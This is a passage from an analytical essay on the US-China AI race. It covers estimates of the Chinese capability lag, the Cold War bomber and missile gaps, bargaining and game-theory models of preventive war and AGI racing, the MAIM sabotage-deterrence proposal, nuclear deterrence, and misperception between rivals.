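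scaling01 measured K3's lag on two broader indexes. It was 1.2 to 1.6 months on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives a lot of weight to agents and short coding tasks, and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's. Both figures look back to the time when an American model first did as well as K3. Looking forward, scaling01 expected Moonshot to match Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after its launch. The margin of error is large. scaling01's 90% range for K3's score on Epoch's index is 4.3 points wide, and Epoch AI found that the frontier advances by 14 points a year, so the range covers nearly four months of progress, almost as much as the gap itself. The newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months, while Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model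 reduces AI gap with U.S*.

The table adds an estimate for a Zhipu AI model from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and two percentages, one by Bloomberg Intelligence from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and one from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The forecast in the last row is from Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

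| Period or model | Source of the estimate | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| March 2026 | Stanford's AI Index | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| The same model | DeepSeek's own tests | about 2 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
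| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, two indexes | 1.2–1.6 or 4.4–5.3 months |
| October 2026 | China Daily | about 3% |
| Forecast, November 2026 | Ahmed | up to 9 months |

Ahmed's figure is a forecast, and China did not suddenly fall behind in November. The forecast reflects chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Some Chinese analysts also expect the gap to last. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang as saying it could persist "for quite some time", though Xiang thinks China could match or beat the United States at making practical AI cheap and widely available. Kyle Chan testified to Congress that China is also competing in efficiency, adoption and AI in the physical world, and that the lag of its best model does not measure its progress in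 these areas.

Scores also don't show where a model's ability came from. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but that analysts also credit efficient engineering. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Zhipu AI and its Chinese rival MiniMax combined. A company that stays within months of the frontier on so much less compute has very good engineers, outside help or both. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer ask instead how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. China would slow down too if its progress depends mostly on American chips and models, but would catch up if that progress is mostly homegrown.

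### Why measurement is getting harder

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its tasks, which are mostly software, were doubling about every 3.6 months. They were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At this rate, a state with an eight-month lead has models with a time horizon nearly five times as long as its rival's, and an intelligence estimate of a rival's time horizon that was accurate a year ago is now too low by a factor of ten.

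Better models are also harder to test. METR found that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so comparing models with people no longer shows how good the best models are at such work. Testers need longer tasks, which cost more to create, and much valuable research has no known answers to grade against. A foreign government has the same difficulties and often cannot get hold of the model.

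### The bomber and missile gaps

In July 1955, at an air show near Moscow, Soviet pilots flew ten new long-range Bison bombers past the crowd, circled out of sight and flew past again with eight more, so American observers counted 28 bombers instead of 18. Analysts took this as a sign of mass production and projected that the Soviet Union could have up to 800 long-range bombers by 1960. Congress gave the US Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for. Starting in July 1956, photographs of Soviet airfields from American U-2 spy planes showed far fewer bombers than the analysts expected. In 1960 the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 long-range bombers, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s and an even larger fleet of medium bombers.

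By then Washington was worried about missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The estimate was based on what Soviet industry could build, because nobody in Washington knew how many missiles it had built. Air Force intelligence, whose service wanted more missiles and bombers, gave high numbers, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign, but in 1961 the Soviet Union had about four operational launchers.

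U-2 flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union when Soviet air defences shot one down in May 1960, ending the flights. That August, an American Corona satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. In June 1961, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 launchers. More satellite pictures settled the question, and American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 that September.

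By then, fear of the gap had helped push Washington to expand its missile force rapidly and to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. The expansion continued after the gap proved imaginary. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States was well ahead, so Khrushchev could no longer bluff. Better measurement had corrected the American error, but it had also exposed the Soviet weakness that helped lead Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba the following year.

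AI has no equivalent of the Corona satellite, which could photograph early intercontinental missile sites because they were large, took years to build and did not move. Satellite images can reveal data centres and help analysts estimate their power use, but they cannot measure software. In the worked example, even a perfect count of the chips would leave analysts uncertain by a factor of three either way. A laboratory can also improve a model and copy it to thousands of machines without any change visible to a satellite. The American errors of the 1950s were all overestimates of the rival, whereas people have misjudged AI in both directions. American officials took comfort in a lead they may have overestimated, and after Kimi K3 was released, commentators declared that lead gone although K3 was still well behind in cyber capabilities.

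### Does faster progress make a rival easier to read?

Kreps argues for quick, visible progress towards AGI, which would shorten the ambiguous period. The argument assumes moderate openness, in which rival governments can follow published test results and the size of training runs without inspecting each other's laboratories. Kreps also expects AGI to help by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, but concedes that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may put itself at a disadvantage.

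Brundage thinks speed is the danger because the Cold War powers had years to develop deterrence and regular talks, whereas AI could transform a state's strategic position within weeks or months. Brundage already saw signs of haste in 2025, when companies gave outside testers days or weeks with a new model, though two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months before release.

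In a hypothetical case where the ambiguous period lasts 20 years and carries a 2% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 33%. A three-year race is safer only if its yearly risk stays below about 12.6%, roughly six times the 2% rate. Kreps has to believe that speed raises the yearly risk less than about sixfold and that most of the danger ends when AGI arrives. Brundage has little reason to accept the second assumption.

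Events since September 2025 give Kreps some support. Two government institutes corrected the first headlines about Kimi K3's abilities within a week, while the missile gap took about four years to clear up. Brundage had pointed out that the nuclear hotline came only after the Cuban missile crisis, but Trump and Xi agreed on their channel for AI incidents without a scare on that scale.

Rapid progress and plentiful public testing have not produced agreement about who is ahead in AI or by how much. The openness that Kreps assumes is also incomplete, because the strongest American models can stay private for weeks or months, a significant delay at the current pace of progress.

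Brundage's record is also mixed. The forecast of very fast progress has held up well, although Brundage expected superhuman coding and mathematics by the end of 2025, and they probably did not arrive by then. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop users from developing cyberattacks, and CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute found the same of Kimi K3 in joint tests. These findings fit Brundage's worry about cut corners, although they do not show that haste caused the weak safeguards. No government is known to have attacked another to hold back its AI, and the automated "flash war" Brundage describes has not broken out, but fifteen months is too short to rule out either.

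On this evidence, Kreps is right that ambiguity is dangerous, but faster AI progress looks like a poor way to reduce it because every estimate goes out of date sooner. The tests of Kimi K3 reduced confusion because they were quick and public, and they would have been just as useful if progress had been slower.

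## When a feared loss of power makes attack tempting

A government considering an attack on a rising rival has to estimate how strong the rival is today, how strong it will become, and what it will then demand. With AI, estimates of present strength can already be wrong by a large factor, and forecasts can be worse. A simple bargaining model shows how a modest error in the forecast can turn peace into war, and when such an error makes no difference.

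### A bargain that nobody can enforce

Suppose a declining state and a rising state both want a prize, such as control of a sea lane. The prize is worth 1 in each of two periods, now and later, and in each period the states can divide it however they like. If they fight now, the winner takes the prize in both periods. The declining state would win a war now with probability *p*₁ and a war later with a lower probability, *p*₂. War reduces its gains by *c*, in the same units as the prize. It values later gains slightly less than present ones, so it multiplies later gains by δ, a number just below 1.

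Fighting now is worth *p*₁(1 + δ) − *c* to the declining state. The rising state does not want a war while it is weak, so it offers concessions. The most it can give now is the whole prize, worth 1. It could also promise generous terms for later, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong. It will then offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, *p*₂ − *c*, or nothing if *p*₂ is below *c*. If *p*₂ is at least *c*, the best peace the declining state can count on is worth 1 + δ(*p*₂ − *c*).

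The declining state attacks if war is worth more than this peace, which is the case when

δ(*p*₁ − *p*₂) > (1 − *p*₁) + (1 − δ)*c*.

The left side is what the declining state loses by waiting. Its chance of winning falls from *p*₁ to *p*₂, and its share of the later prize falls with it. Multiplying by δ shrinks this loss because it lies in the future. On the right, 1 − *p*₁ is what the state risks by fighting now, since peace would bring all of today's prize for certain and war brings it only with probability *p*₁. The last term, (1 − δ)*c*, is the extra loss from bearing the cost of war now instead of later. It is small because the state loses *c* either way. If it waits, it will later have to accept terms that are worse by *c*, because it could do no better by fighting then.

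In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon derived a condition of this kind for a model with infinitely many periods. In the model, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects to be invaded. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to drive a much harder bargain. The two states in the model agree about their relative strength and understand each other's motives perfectly, so better intelligence would not help them avoid war.

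### How much depends on the forecast

With *p*₁ = 0.7, δ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, war now is worth 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23 to the declining state. If it forecasts a 0.3 chance of winning later, peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.18, so it attacks. If it forecasts 0.4, peace is worth 1.27, so it doesn't attack. The break-even forecast is about 0.36. Two competent analysts could easily differ by ten percentage points about a war several years away, and in this example that difference is enough to determine whether the state attacks.

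The result also depends on how the two sides later divide what they save by not fighting. The calculation above assumes that the rising state keeps all of it. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) applies a stricter test, which is whether even the most generous credible offer would fail. The rising state will never accept less than it could get by fighting, after subtracting its cost of war. It can therefore credibly leave the declining state *p*₂ plus that cost. If that cost is also 0.1, the break-even forecast drops to about 0.16.

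| Forecast chance of winning later | Value of peace if the rising state keeps the savings | Value of peace on the most generous credible terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00: attack | 1.18: attack |
| 0.2 | 1.09: attack | 1.27: peace |
| 0.3 | 1.18: attack | 1.36: peace |
| 0.4 | 1.27: peace | 1.45: peace |

On Powell's terms, neither 0.3 nor 0.4 leads to war. So a rising state that bargains hard is more likely to be attacked than one that rises equally fast but leaves its rival some of the savings.

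Powell also considered the case where the loss of power is permanent and the states are very patient. If war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, the declining state attacks when its chance of winning will fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war destroys 10% of the value, a fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough. If it destroys 20%, the fall has to exceed 25 points, and if it destroys half, no fall is large enough. In the two-period example, on the same generous terms, the fall had to be about 54 points because it mattered for only one later period. People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage expect it to last, which makes even a moderate shift more dangerous.

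A slow shift is safer because the rising state has more time to make concessions while its rival is still strong. Suppose the first period lasts twice as long, so its prize is worth 2, and the other numbers stay the same. War is then worth 1.93 to the rival and peace at least 2, so the rival won't attack, whatever it forecasts.

### What nuclear retaliation changes

If the cost of war, *c*, rises above 0.33 in the two-period example, the declining state never attacks, however bad its forecast. Even if it expects to get nothing later, peace brings it 1 and war brings it 1.33 − *c*. A small risk of nuclear retaliation can raise the expected cost that far. If retaliation would do the attacker damage worth ten times the prize, a 2.3% chance of it raises the expected cost of an attack from 0.1 to 0.33.

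In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) doubt that this will always be enough. They consider a race to superintelligence and assume, for the sake of argument, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. A state about to lose such a race might judge that it could keep a limited attack from escalating. In the example, a government that put the chance of nuclear retaliation at 1% instead of 3% would face an expected loss of 0.2 from attacking, and a bad enough forecast could make it attack.

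The limit of 0.33 also assumes that the worst peace is worth zero, because the declining state can lose only the prize. Its leaders may fear worse, such as the end of their state's independence. Suppose the rising state could later impose any terms that the declining state would still prefer to war, including terms worth less than zero. With a forecast of zero, the declining state would then attack unless the damage from war exceeded 3.3, ten times the earlier limit. How well nuclear weapons deter a preventive attack therefore depends partly on how bad leaders expect life under a much stronger rival to be.

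Katzke and Futerman conclude that racing towards superintelligence risks war with a rival unless the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, doesn't know about the project, or thinks it can still win. They think a project of the necessary size would be very hard to hide. Someone who doubts that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent can reject their argument. But the people most eager to race often want to because they expect that kind of advantage, so they cannot consistently dismiss the danger.

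### Attacking on suspicion

In the model, the shift in power happens without either side choosing it, and both sides can see it coming. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro changed both assumptions in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They start from the idea that shifts large and fast enough to cause war usually follow a government's decision to arm, such as a decision to build nuclear weapons, and seldom come from economic growth alone. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, presents this as one of the paper's two new ideas.

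If everyone could see a government's decision to arm, the threat of a preventive attack would deter it, and there would be peace. When a government can arm in secret, it may hope to finish before its rival can stop it. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion. Debs and Monteiro applied this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, when Iraq no longer had a nuclear programme.

With the earlier numbers, if a secret programme would cut the declining state's later chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.1 and the rising state sets the later terms, attacking is the better choice once the declining state thinks the programme is about 57% likely to exist. A government that always attacked at this level of suspicion would be wrong in more than four cases out of ten. If the declining state's chance of winning were 0.8 now, and would stay at 0.8 without a programme, it would attack at 33%,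 and two of every three such attacks would hit a state with no secret programme. This agrees with Debs and Monteiro's result that states launch more mistaken preventive wars when such wars are easier to win.

AI fits their argument better than nuclear weapons do in some ways, since a government can choose to put large amounts of compute into a secret project that a rival would have trouble detecting. But companies build most of the leading models to sell them, and the gains spread through the economy. A government could therefore mistake a rival's ordinary commercial growth for a decision to arm.

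### Who would attack over AGI?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out a framework of variables that affect the pressure for preventive war and apply it to AGI in three scenarios. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and they assume rapid technical progress to concentrate on the politics. They judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but they think a state that already has AGI is more likely to fight to keep its monopoly than a state without AGI is to fight to prevent one.

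The bargaining model suggests that the state that is ahead may be more likely to attack because it has the better opportunity, even though the state that is behind has more to fear and so a stronger motive. A state with a monopoly on AGI is strong while the monopoly lasts, but the model treats it as a declining state because its lead will shrink once others build AGI. In the example, a state with a 90% chance of winning now would attack to stop that chance from falling below 78%. A state with a 60% chance would attack only if it expected that chance to fall below 14%, and a state with less than about a 58% chance would never attack.

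The paper later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, used it to describe a dilemma for people who advise governments. Convincing leaders that AI will be extremely powerful helps them prepare for it, but also gives them more reason to attack a rival who is about to get it. The newsletter presents the case for keeping quiet without endorsing it, and silence looks impractical now that heads of government talk about superintelligence in public.

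Leaders' beliefs matter so much because every number in the model is somebody's estimate. Karl Mueller makes this point about AGI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and sorts the ways of averting an attack on AGI development into denial, punishment and inducement. Denial means protecting or dispersing the facilities so that an attack looks less likely to work. Punishment means threatening retaliation so that the attacker expects to suffer more. Inducement means offering benefits, such as openness or shared technology, that make peace more attractive. Mueller also warns that threats of punishment work badly against covert attacks, because the victim has to know whom to punish.

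Sharing technology is also difficult because a state that gives up a source of power will be weaker in later bargaining. *Rationalist explanations for war* gives the example of Finland, which refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Advanced chips are similar, since a country that sells them to settle one dispute may face a stronger opponent in the next. Fearon showed in 1996 that such concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance of power only a little, but Powell found that they become dangerous when one more would change it a lot.

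Whether AI will produce such jumps is therefore one of the main points in dispute. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr expects many small advances that arrive unevenly, with AI far ahead of people in some fields while others lag. New discoveries would still need testing, and new products would need factories. He also thinks that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and do not expect a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. If that is right, Beijing does not expect to lose nearly enough power to make an attack attractive.

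The recent pace of progress counts against part of this argument, because AI capabilities can now change a great deal in a year and most governments need longer than that to negotiate a treaty. Military power mostly grows more slowly, so Mazarr's gradual path is still plausible for armies and navies, but less so for cyber operations.

### Two games about the race

Well before any government considers an attack, it has to decide how fast to develop AGI. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two countries. Each picks either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to safety. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff of *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance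 drops to *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, *r* is subtracted from both countries' payoffs to represent dangers such as misuse of the AGI, loss of control over it or conflict between great powers.

Accelerating against a country that holds back brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the extra chance of winning times the value of winning. If this exceeds *r*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither accelerated. If *r* is larger, the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither country can improve on by changing only its own choice. In one, both countries hold back, and in the other, both accelerate.

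In an invented case where *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the expected gain from accelerating is 2 points. The payoffs for a smaller and a larger shared loss are as follows.

| Choices | Payoffs if the shared cost is 1 | Payoffs if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the baseline pace | 6 each | 6 each |
| One accelerates alone | 7 for it, 3 for the other | 5 for it, 1 for the other |
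| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments see the same costs and benefits. If one government believed the cost was 1 and the other believed it was 3, the optimistic government would accelerate whatever the other did. The worried government would know this and accelerate too, because a payoff of 3 is better than a payoff of 1. So one government that thinks the danger is small is enough to start a race that the other considers very dangerous.

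In the model, the full danger arises as soon as any country accelerates. The worried government therefore accelerates, because holding back while its rival accelerates would make it no safer and would reduce its chance of winning. The researchers list this among the assumptions that further work could change, and changing it can reverse the result. If the danger reduced payoffs by 3 when one country accelerated but by 6 when both did, a country facing an accelerating rival would get 1 by holding back and 0 by accelerating. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. The result therefore depends heavily on whether a second reckless project adds to the danger. It probably does, since two projects can fail in separate ways.

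In a repeated version of the game, countries receive some ordinary returns from AI each round until AGI arrives. They can agree to hold back, and to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. When AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, this agreement can last as long as both countries are better off per round under mutual restraint than under mutual acceleration. The incentive to cheat grows as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain in which to punish cheating. The agreement also works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

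Neither country in this model can attack the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes that possibility in a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable.

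The two papers thus disagree about repetition, which can support cooperation in one and worsens competition in the other. The threat of punishment in the next round deters cheating only if the punisher can still act by then. If a breakthrough could let one side disarm the other, repetition mainly gives each side more occasions to fear such a breakthrough. The papers agree that restraint could become attractive if both governments recognise a danger that neither can escape by winning. In Root's last model, accumulating risks from misuse, uncontrolled AI and the spread of the technology could lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

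### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They named their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

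Their argument, as Wildeford summarizes it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, starts from the claim that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate the world. A rival would feel threatened even if the builder lost control of the system, since the rival would then face a superintelligence that nobody controlled. They conclude that states will sabotage any project that looks likely to succeed and that, because every government can foresee this, none will make an open bid for dominance. They mean this partly as a forecast, and wrote in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that they expect MAIM to become the default as nations notice the possibility. They still want governments to maintain it carefully, for instance by making clear in advance how they would respond, and to combine it with limits on the spread of dangerous AI and efforts to stay competitive.

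MAIM would solve the commitment problem earlier, by using the threat of sabotage to deter the rising state from seeking the power that it could not credibly promise to use with restraint. This is the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's model, in which no state dares to arm because the others would see it. MAIM therefore depends on how well governments can see one another's progress, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

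RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that the threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also see no obvious point at which to attack, so a government would have to risk war on uncertain intelligence. A state that believed it could build superintelligence before being attacked might speed up instead of stopping, because the superintelligence would then protect it. Each side would grow more suspicious of the other, and the result could be what the researchers call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

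Mazarr adds that MAIM misuses the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because neither side could disarm the other, so neither gained by attacking first. Under MAIM, each side must be able and willing to attack first.

Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to the critics later in 2025. They argued that deterrence can work without a perfectly sharp threshold, as it did in the Cold War, and that the best warning sign is a project that hands AI research over to AI systems, an effort large enough for intelligence services to notice. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, partly supports their argument. According to the paper, China will probably follow American AI development closely, and American projects are probably not secure enough to prevent this. But the paper also notes that doubts that today's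 kind of language model will lead to superintelligence seem more common among influential people in China than in the United States. A government with those doubts could feel unthreatened even if it saw everything in an American laboratory.

The reply answers the objection about secrecy better than the one about thresholds. Chips and buildings are hard to hide, and spies can learn what satellites can't. But the suggested warning sign no longer marks a clear moment. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, and their share of the work can grow a little each month. A government watching for this sign would have to pick a date almost arbitrarily, while its rival could honestly say that nothing had changed.

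RAND's objection about hundreds of targets is also weaker than it seems, because a saboteur may only want to delay a project. In the two-period example with a forecast of 0.3, stopping the shift in power would be worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 to the declining state, so an attempt with a 30% chance of success is worth about 0.11. If the loss from nuclear war would be ten times the value of the prize, the attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of causing nuclear war is below about 1.1%. A government might well believe the risk is that low for a minor, deniable operation, but could not believe it for an open attack on its rival's main computing centres. MAIM's threat is therefore most believable for the operations that would achieve least. It may lead governments to expect occasional sabotage, but it is a weak reason to expect them to give up on superintelligence.

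Several of the RAND critics would rather make sabotage pointless. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the American AI industry resilient enough to keep going after an attack, like nuclear forces that could survive a first strike. In the example, cutting the chance of success from 30% to 10% would reduce the value of an attempt to 0.036. However, such resilience protects a country's lead as well as its peace. A rival that can no longer delay an American project may think more seriously about options more drastic than sabotage if it still fears what the project will produce.

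### Would AGI undo nuclear deterrence?

All these arguments are less alarming if a state that falls behind in AI can still protect itself with nuclear weapons. Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it can, because no attacker could count on an untested disarming strike. The defender can also use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its launch systems off any network and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Fearon expects attempts to build a perfect missile defence to fail for similar reasons.

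A disarming strike would have to destroy essentially every weapon. If a state has 300 nuclear weapons and an attacker can destroy each one with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At 99.9% it is about 74%, which still leaves roughly one chance in four that at least one weapon survives. Real failures would not be independent, and a single flaw in an untested plan could leave most of the defender's force intact.

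Even a state whose economy and conventional forces had grown enormously through AGI therefore could not safely invade another nuclear power. This limits how much a declining state could lose by keeping the peace, and so limits its reason to attack preventively. Fearon worries more that AGI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction, or help outsiders turn a society against itself. The deterrence argument is weaker for states with only a few nuclear weapons. It is also much weaker when the stakes are lower than survival, as with trade terms or disputed islands, because a threat of nuclear war over them is hard to believe.

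Some analysts fear that AI will find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and a government cannot easily be sure that a rival's secret system doesn't work. In reply to Fearon, Rendall and colleagues argue that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Miles Brundage similarly warns, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a state may feel it must strike first if it thinks its deterrent is about to fail.

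A state in this position would be attacking preemptively, because it thinks its rival is about to attack and that going first is an advantage. *Rationalist explanations for war* shows that this advantage rules out a peaceful deal only if the gain in the chance of winning from striking first exceeds the two sides' combined cost of war. If war costs each side 0.1, a gain of more than 20 percentage points is enough. Between nuclear powers, the combined cost is normally so high that no gain could exceed it. But a strike that disarmed the victim would also spare the attacker from retaliation, so a leader who believes such a strike is possible will think the rival would face low costs as well as large gains from striking.

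Fearon judges that first-strike advantages have rarely caused wars on their own, and that even European leaders in July 1914 did not think war was inevitable just because striking first brought an advantage. Such advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle, because they leave fewer deals that both sides would keep. Rendall and colleagues' warning is more convincing as a claim about how crises escalate. An imagined threat to a country's nuclear forces is unlikely to start a war outside a crisis, but it could make a crisis over something else much harder to stop.

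Fear could also change how a state controls its weapons long before any crisis. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand" system, which could have partly automated retaliation. A government that automated launch decisions for fear of a disarming strike that was never possible would make accidental nuclear war more likely.

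## How intentions are misread

Ordinary commerce can create suspicions that lead a government to attack. Suppose a company builds a very large data centre to sell AI services to hospitals and banks. The data centre is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, because its computers could also search for flaws in a foreign power grid. The company hides its customer list and training methods from competitors, so a rival government's analysts can see the building but not who the customers are. The analysts would be blamed more for missing a weapons programme than for wrongly reporting one, so they report that the data centre may be part of one. Their government blocks chip sales to the company. The company's own government responds by withholding minerals, which the analysts take as proof that they were right.

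Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explain why analysts cannot simply ask for an inspection of a rival's AI. Nuclear technology needs visible plants with few other uses, so inspectors can visit one without learning much about the rest of the economy. AI runs through the whole economy and the armed forces. To find out whether a model guides missiles or delivery vans, inspectors would have to examine the model, its data and its users, which would expose military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" for arms control, and would prefer common standards that make military systems recognisable from outside. Until such standards exist, even a peaceful government has good reasons to refuse inspection, so its rivals learn little from a refusal.

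### How the same evidence leads to different conclusions

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the analysts can go wrong. They initially put the chance that the rival is planning aggression at 30%. An aggressive state would build such a data centre with probability 0.9 and a peaceful one with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, seeing the data centre built multiplies the odds of aggression by 0.9/0.7, which raises the estimate to about 36%. After the chip ban, an aggressive state would retaliate with probability 0.9 and a peaceful one with probability 0.8, since few governments accept a ban without responding.

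A second team assumes the worst and puts the probability that a peaceful state would build the data centre at only 0.3. It also forgets that the state held back minerals in retaliation for the ban, so it puts the probability that a peaceful state would have done this at only 0.2.

| Stage | Careful team's estimate of aggression | Worst-case team's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 30% | 30% |
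| After construction begins | 36% | 56% |
| After the rival retaliates | 38% | 85% |

The second team's larger mistake is about the retaliation, and Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* describes the habit behind it. A government credits its own policy when a rival does what it wants, but when the rival does something unwelcome, it blames the rival's character or plans and overlooks its own part. In the trade clash of autumn 2025, for example, Washington and Beijing each presented its own restrictions as a reply to the other's.

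An attempt to reassure can be misread as a threat. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Swaine (2026) recalls a closed-door crisis simulation from the 2010s with American and Chinese participants. The Americans moved an aircraft carrier away from a dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting to calm Beijing. The move deeply alarmed the Chinese team, because the carrier could still launch attacks from its new position and was now harder to hit. This is a single episode recounted by one of the simulation's organisers, but the Chinese reading was understandable, since a state might move a ship out of missile range either to avoid a war or to prepare to start one.

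### When firmness calms a rival and when it alarms one

Jervis set out two models of how states respond to pressure. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness, so concessions encourage it and firmness restrains it. The usual example is Hitler, who took more after Britain and France let him take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938. In the spiral model, the rival mainly wants to be safe, but it sees firmness as preparation for attack and arms in response, which leaves both sides less secure. People who favour this model often point to the outbreak of war in 1914.

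The two models lead to opposite policies, and the right choice depends on the rival's aims, which the government cannot see. If being soft on an aggressor would do as much harm as being hard on a frightened state, firmness is the better policy only when the chance that the rival is an aggressor is above 50%. Restraint would then be the better policy under the careful team's estimate of 38%, and a tougher line would be better under the other team's estimate of 85%.

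Beliefs about AI can make this difference irrelevant. If a government thinks that being soft on an aggressor would do it ten times as much harm as a needless quarrel, firmness is the better choice whenever the probability of facing an aggressor is above about 9%. Both teams would then recommend firmness, and better intelligence about the rival's intentions would change that advice only if it almost ruled out aggression. So leaders who expect the winner of the AI race to take everything have less use for accurate information about each other than leaders who expect the winner to gain a modest advantage.

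Jervis advised governments unsure which model applies to look for policies that do tolerably well under both. With AI, a government might focus on protecting its own networks, which would help against an aggressor and give a frightened rival little reason to worry. Even then, the security dilemma remains, because both sides use many of the same programs.

### How Chinese observers read the United States

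In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Chinese military researchers took a strong interest. Xiao (2025), quoted in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), found that these researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with American state power and "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

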